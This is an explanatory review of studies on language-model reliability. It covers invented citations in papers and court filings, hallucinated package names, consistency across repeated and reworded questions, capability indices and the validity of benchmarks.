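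An audit can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, but later withdrew that figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The auditing program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces and stray text made real identifiers look false. When İlter used the papers' source files and checked doubtful entries by hand, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were found to be invented, 11 of them in two papers.

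Not every flagged reference is invented, so counts of them need careful interpretation. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference for human review. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented. Confirmed cases at the field's SIGCSE conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

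Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which makes language models the most likely main cause of the increase in invented references. Companies that sell fraudulent papers may also be responsible, as the *Lancet* letter acknowledges, and the evidence does not prove that a model wrote any particular invented reference.

### Court filings

The most widely cited count of AI hallucinations in court cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, usually fake citations. It excludes invented cases that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention.

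The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 by late December, with some 90% decided that year. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

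The database is growing faster. It gained about 1,470 cases in a little over nine months of 2026, compared with roughly 640 decisions written in all of 2025. This does not establish that a larger share of filings contains invented material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Opponents and judges may be checking citations more often, and people who know about the database may report more cases to it.

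The number of invented citations can rise while the models improve. If three times as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the number of cases would increase by 50%. Something similar may be happening in science. The *Lancet* figures are a rate per paper, not per reference that a model wrote, so invented references can become more common in journals even as newer models invent them less often.

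### What search and automatic checks catch

A model that can search can copy a reference from a record instead of recalling it, but the quality of the search matters. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) tested six chatbots by asking them for medical references and scoring the errors, with higher scores being worse. Elicit and SciSpace, which are built to search research papers, scored 1. Bing's chatbot could search the web but scored 11, the same as ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Across the chatbots, 34% of references had a false title and 62% were not relevant to the question. Those products are now old, but citing real papers that are irrelevant to the question remains a problem.

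UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These figures include misstatements of the law and real sources cited for claims they do not support, as well as invented cases.

Automatic checks work best on invented packages or references that match nothing real. For software, *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them. But a name that exists is not always the right one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a registry check with a program that looks for suspicious packages. Half of the names they flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the registry check alone would have passed them. Their examples include "pil" and "tabula", which are also the names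 programmers use in code for the real packages Pillow and tabula-py. A developer who sees such a name in correct code and tries to install it could get the wrong package.

References have a similar weakness. Nine of İlter's 13 inventions mixed details of real papers with false ones, and two of those nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works listed in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them, so someone who looks one up may conclude that it is real.

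Many invented references get through unchecked. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained. Automatic title searches before peer review could catch many of them with little effort.

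Such searches don't show whether a real source supports the claim attached to it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run themselves, cites CiteTracer, a framework that checks this separately from whether the source exists. Checking for support is slower because a person or program has to read the source.

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave current models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked whether anyone had already studied them. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied when asked for just a judgement, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the others, it overstated what related papers had established, which made the questions sound partly answered. All six leading systems tested had a gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage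 points.

The models recognised most of these overstatements, which they had missed while writing, when Zyskind had them check the full text of each cited paper in a separate step. Building the final answer from the model's own judgement and those checks raised Astra's rate of plain, correct answers from 8% to 95%.

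## How model version, wording and repetition change the findings

Zyskind got far more plain, correct answers from the same model, GPT-6 Astra, by changing the steps it followed. A published score therefore applies to a particular model, task and prompt, and often to a single try. A finding may hold for a newer model but not for a reworded question, so researchers have to check newer models, other tasks, other prompts and repeated tries separately.

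### Business hypotheses in 2024 and 2025

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested two generations of ChatGPT on the same 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles published since 2021. ChatGPT had to judge each hypothesis true or false, and an answer counted as right if it matched the article's finding. The researchers asked about each hypothesis ten times with an identical prompt. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was right 80% in mid-2025.

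Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so Cicek and colleagues adjusted for chance:

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}=\frac{0.80-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.60$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. The result means that GPT-5 mini got 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, not that it got 60% of the answers right. The same correction gives 53% for GPT-3.5.

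This correction is too small. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the articles had not supported. It could reach 80% overall only if the articles had supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would also have scored at least 76%. With $g$ at 76% or more, the corrected score is at most about 16%.

Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to confirm whatever statement it receives. But it could also answer "true" often because it has learned that journals mostly publish supported hypotheses. Reversing some hypotheses, such as changing "this kind of advertising raises spending" to "lowers spending", would help to separate the two explanations. In the studies of moral dilemmas, by contrast, most models leaned towards "no".

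The researchers also infer that ChatGPT struggles with conditional reasoning. It averaged 7.4 right answers out of ten on hypotheses in which an effect depends on circumstances, and 9.3 on those that describe a chain of causes. But a model that called nearly everything true would show the same pattern if the articles supported fewer of the conditional hypotheses.

### How far the frontier has moved

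GPT-5 mini is a small version of GPT-5, so it understates what the later generation could do. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows by roughly how much. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. For each benchmark it fits a curve of the form

$$\text{expected result}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's index score, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k$ sets how steeply results rise. Take an invented benchmark with $D=150$ and $k=0.2$. A model with an index score of 144 would get 23% on it, and one with 174 would get 99%. On a benchmark with $D=110$, both would get over 99%, so the easier test could not tell them apart.

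Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The first four scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last two from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Index score | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 117 | Cicek and colleagues' first test |
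| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132 | Among the best models in mid-2024 |
| GPT-5 mini | 144 | Cicek and colleagues' second test |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Full-size model released with GPT-5 mini |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Record until November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Record set in November 2026 |

GPT-5 mini's score from Epoch AI is about halfway between those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison is approximate, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's score could plausibly be anywhere from 101 to 122. Epoch AI also changed its method before the last score, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

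Fable 5.2 would not necessarily do much better on the business hypotheses, because a gain of 27 index points brought only 3.5 more correct answers per hundred. A one-sentence hypothesis may not contain enough information to predict the experiment's result, and there is no human baseline to show how a marketing professor would score.

Other results have changed much faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 solved 88%. Anyone who concluded from Opus 4.5 that language models could not do such mathematics would have been wrong within months. But when Churilov repeated the package test on newer models, the lowest rate of invented names was the same as in 2024.

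### Right once and right every time

Running a test once does not show how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right on a single try. If it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and each try is independent, the chance that it answers a given question correctly five times in a row is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. But if it always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, it will get 90% of them right five times in a row.

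GPT-5 mini usually gave the same answer each time it was asked about a business hypothesis. It was right in all ten tries on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong in all ten on another 13.9%. If its errors had been independent, a model with 80% accuracy would have been right all ten times on only 11%. *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave identical answers for only 73% of the statements, but that figure leaves out the answers that were consistently wrong, and the correct figure is about 87%.

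Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers. This would expose the 13% of cases where the answer varied, but not the 14% where the model repeated the same mistake.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested repetition on 18 newer models. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three variants with different names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random were all right is

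$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If a model gets five of six answers right, this is 5/15, or 33%, although its accuracy on a single try is 83%. To score on the strictest measure, a model had to get all 16 answers right, four for each question in a family. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | One try right | Four tries at one question all right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
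| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Part of that drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. If the errors had been independent, the average would have been about 60%. Repetition alone lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost nothing, because the model usually failed the same questions every time.

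About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on visual ones. The headline figure of 86% is therefore weak evidence about theory or ethics. On questions without images, the nine highest-ranked models got every answer right in 83% to 97% of families.

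In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either answered the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to the hallucination and borrowed reasoning that critics complain about.

These scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The scores also cannot show that models are less consistent than people, because the people tested never answered the variants or repeated a question. Working with only pen and paper, they got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

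### Small changes in the question

Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. For a model that repeats its mistakes, asking a variant of the question is therefore a better check than asking the same one again.

One family of four question variants tested spatial reasoning. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant, on which 78 of 108 answers were wrong. On the other three variants combined, 11 of 324 answers were wrong. A researcher who used only the hard variant would conclude that models from three companies lacked the skill, while one who used any of the others would conclude that nearly all the models had it.

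Models can also be more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests models as stand-ins for people in surveys. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. This consistency is useful in an adviser, but it means the models imitate the public poorly.

When researchers reversed the answer options in a question about attention to politics, the share choosing one of the answers fell by 4.4 percentage points among people, 0.3 points for OpenAI's model and 10.6 points for Mistral's. Sensitivity to wording therefore varies between models, and stability on one task doesn't guarantee stability on another. LLM judges reversed many of their verdicts on novelty when the prompt changed.

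The wording of the marking scheme matters as well, as Zhu and Lazar's rewritten criteria for moral analysis showed.

### Skills that do not rise together

A high overall score is a poor guide to how well a model does on any one task. Claude Fable 5.2 is five points above GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index, but it got all 16 answers right in only 73.7% of families, against 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the top two on its index, met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

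How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to how well models do on it. Across 19 categories of question in Kelly and colleagues' study, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy, which models often got wrong.

Fixing one of the critics' complaints might worsen another. If new ideas and false statements came from the same tendency, making a model more factual would also make it less original. Das and Srivastava's theorem gives some support to this idea for arbitrary facts, which a model cannot check against anything else it has learned.

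Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, looked for such a trade-off in 79 models. Every model answered the same 80 prompts, with tasks such as improvising a repair with limited tools and writing a story that stays within a list of facts. A program scored each answer for imagination (novelty that the prompt allows) and hallucination (content that the prompt does not support).

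Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods, which gave 189 correlations. Only 23 passed their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that drew better analogies were less likely to carry over facts that were true only of the original subject.

The overall correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41, so more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less. Controlling for general ability shrank it to −0.09, which suggests that stronger models simply do better at both. But the control may remove too much, because for some models it relied on their other imagination scores. Ratings by human readers gave a correlation of only −0.14.

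Some of the negative correlation may also come from the scoring. Two of the three methods lower a model's imagination score when its answer goes beyond what the prompt supports, and such answers also count as hallucination. The third method, which makes no such adjustment, produced six of the 22 negative results.

The study therefore provides no evidence that a model has to hallucinate more to be imaginative. It goes further and calls imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, but a correlation cannot establish that. It also tested the models with reasoning turned off, on short exercises that are far from developing a theory.

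### What 445 benchmarks measure

Repeating a test on more models, prompts and tasks cannot make it valid if it measures the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
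| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely accept. The definitions of "depth" and "moral reasoning" are also contested, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about either quality even when they agree on what the models did.

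A test can also measure something it wasn't meant to. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers use to test reasoning. A model can reason correctly about a problem and still get the answer wrong because of an arithmetic error. It can also score higher because it saw the problems in training, and models have scored lower on newly written problems of the same kind.

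The lack of statistics makes small differences between models hard to interpret. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}\approx 0.08$$

or about eight points either way, so a rival that scores 84 may be no better. Tang and colleagues compared 1,653 pairs of models on imagination and found a reliable difference in only 54 pairs, even though the models had all answered the same prompts.

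The review's reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them assessed (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out tests that companies publish outside these conferences and everything after 2024. One test it leaves out, Kelly and colleagues' exam, reports margins of error and a human baseline.

### Old models in new papers

Research on language models dates quickly because each stage of publication takes time. GPT-3.5 was already well behind the best models when Cicek and colleagues tested it in mid-2024. They ran their second test a year later, and the article appeared in the autumn of 2025. In March 2026, Petrova's report still used the present tense, saying that AI programs "struggle" to evaluate scientific statements. By then, several models had scored higher on the Epoch index than even the full-size GPT-5.

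Providers can also retire a model during a study. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google retired it before the final tests and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who repeats a test under an old model's name may therefore be testing a different model.

A failure by one old model is weak evidence that language models in general cannot do a task, as the mathematics results show, and equally weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The two models that Cicek and colleagues tested tended to succeed and fail on the same hypotheses, with a correlation of 0.77 between their scores.

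A newer version of a model may fail at a task that an older version could do, because developers change how models behave as well as what they know. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5 did. One success proves that a language model can do the task under some conditions, but other models may fail at it, and the same model may not succeed every time.

Rerunning a test on current models is the most direct way to find out whether an old result still holds, and Queen and Zou have done this for many published findings. A useful rerun of the business hypotheses would include reversed versions and several wordings of each. It would also need hypotheses from articles published after the models' training ended, because the original 719 come from open-access papers that a newer model may have been trained on.
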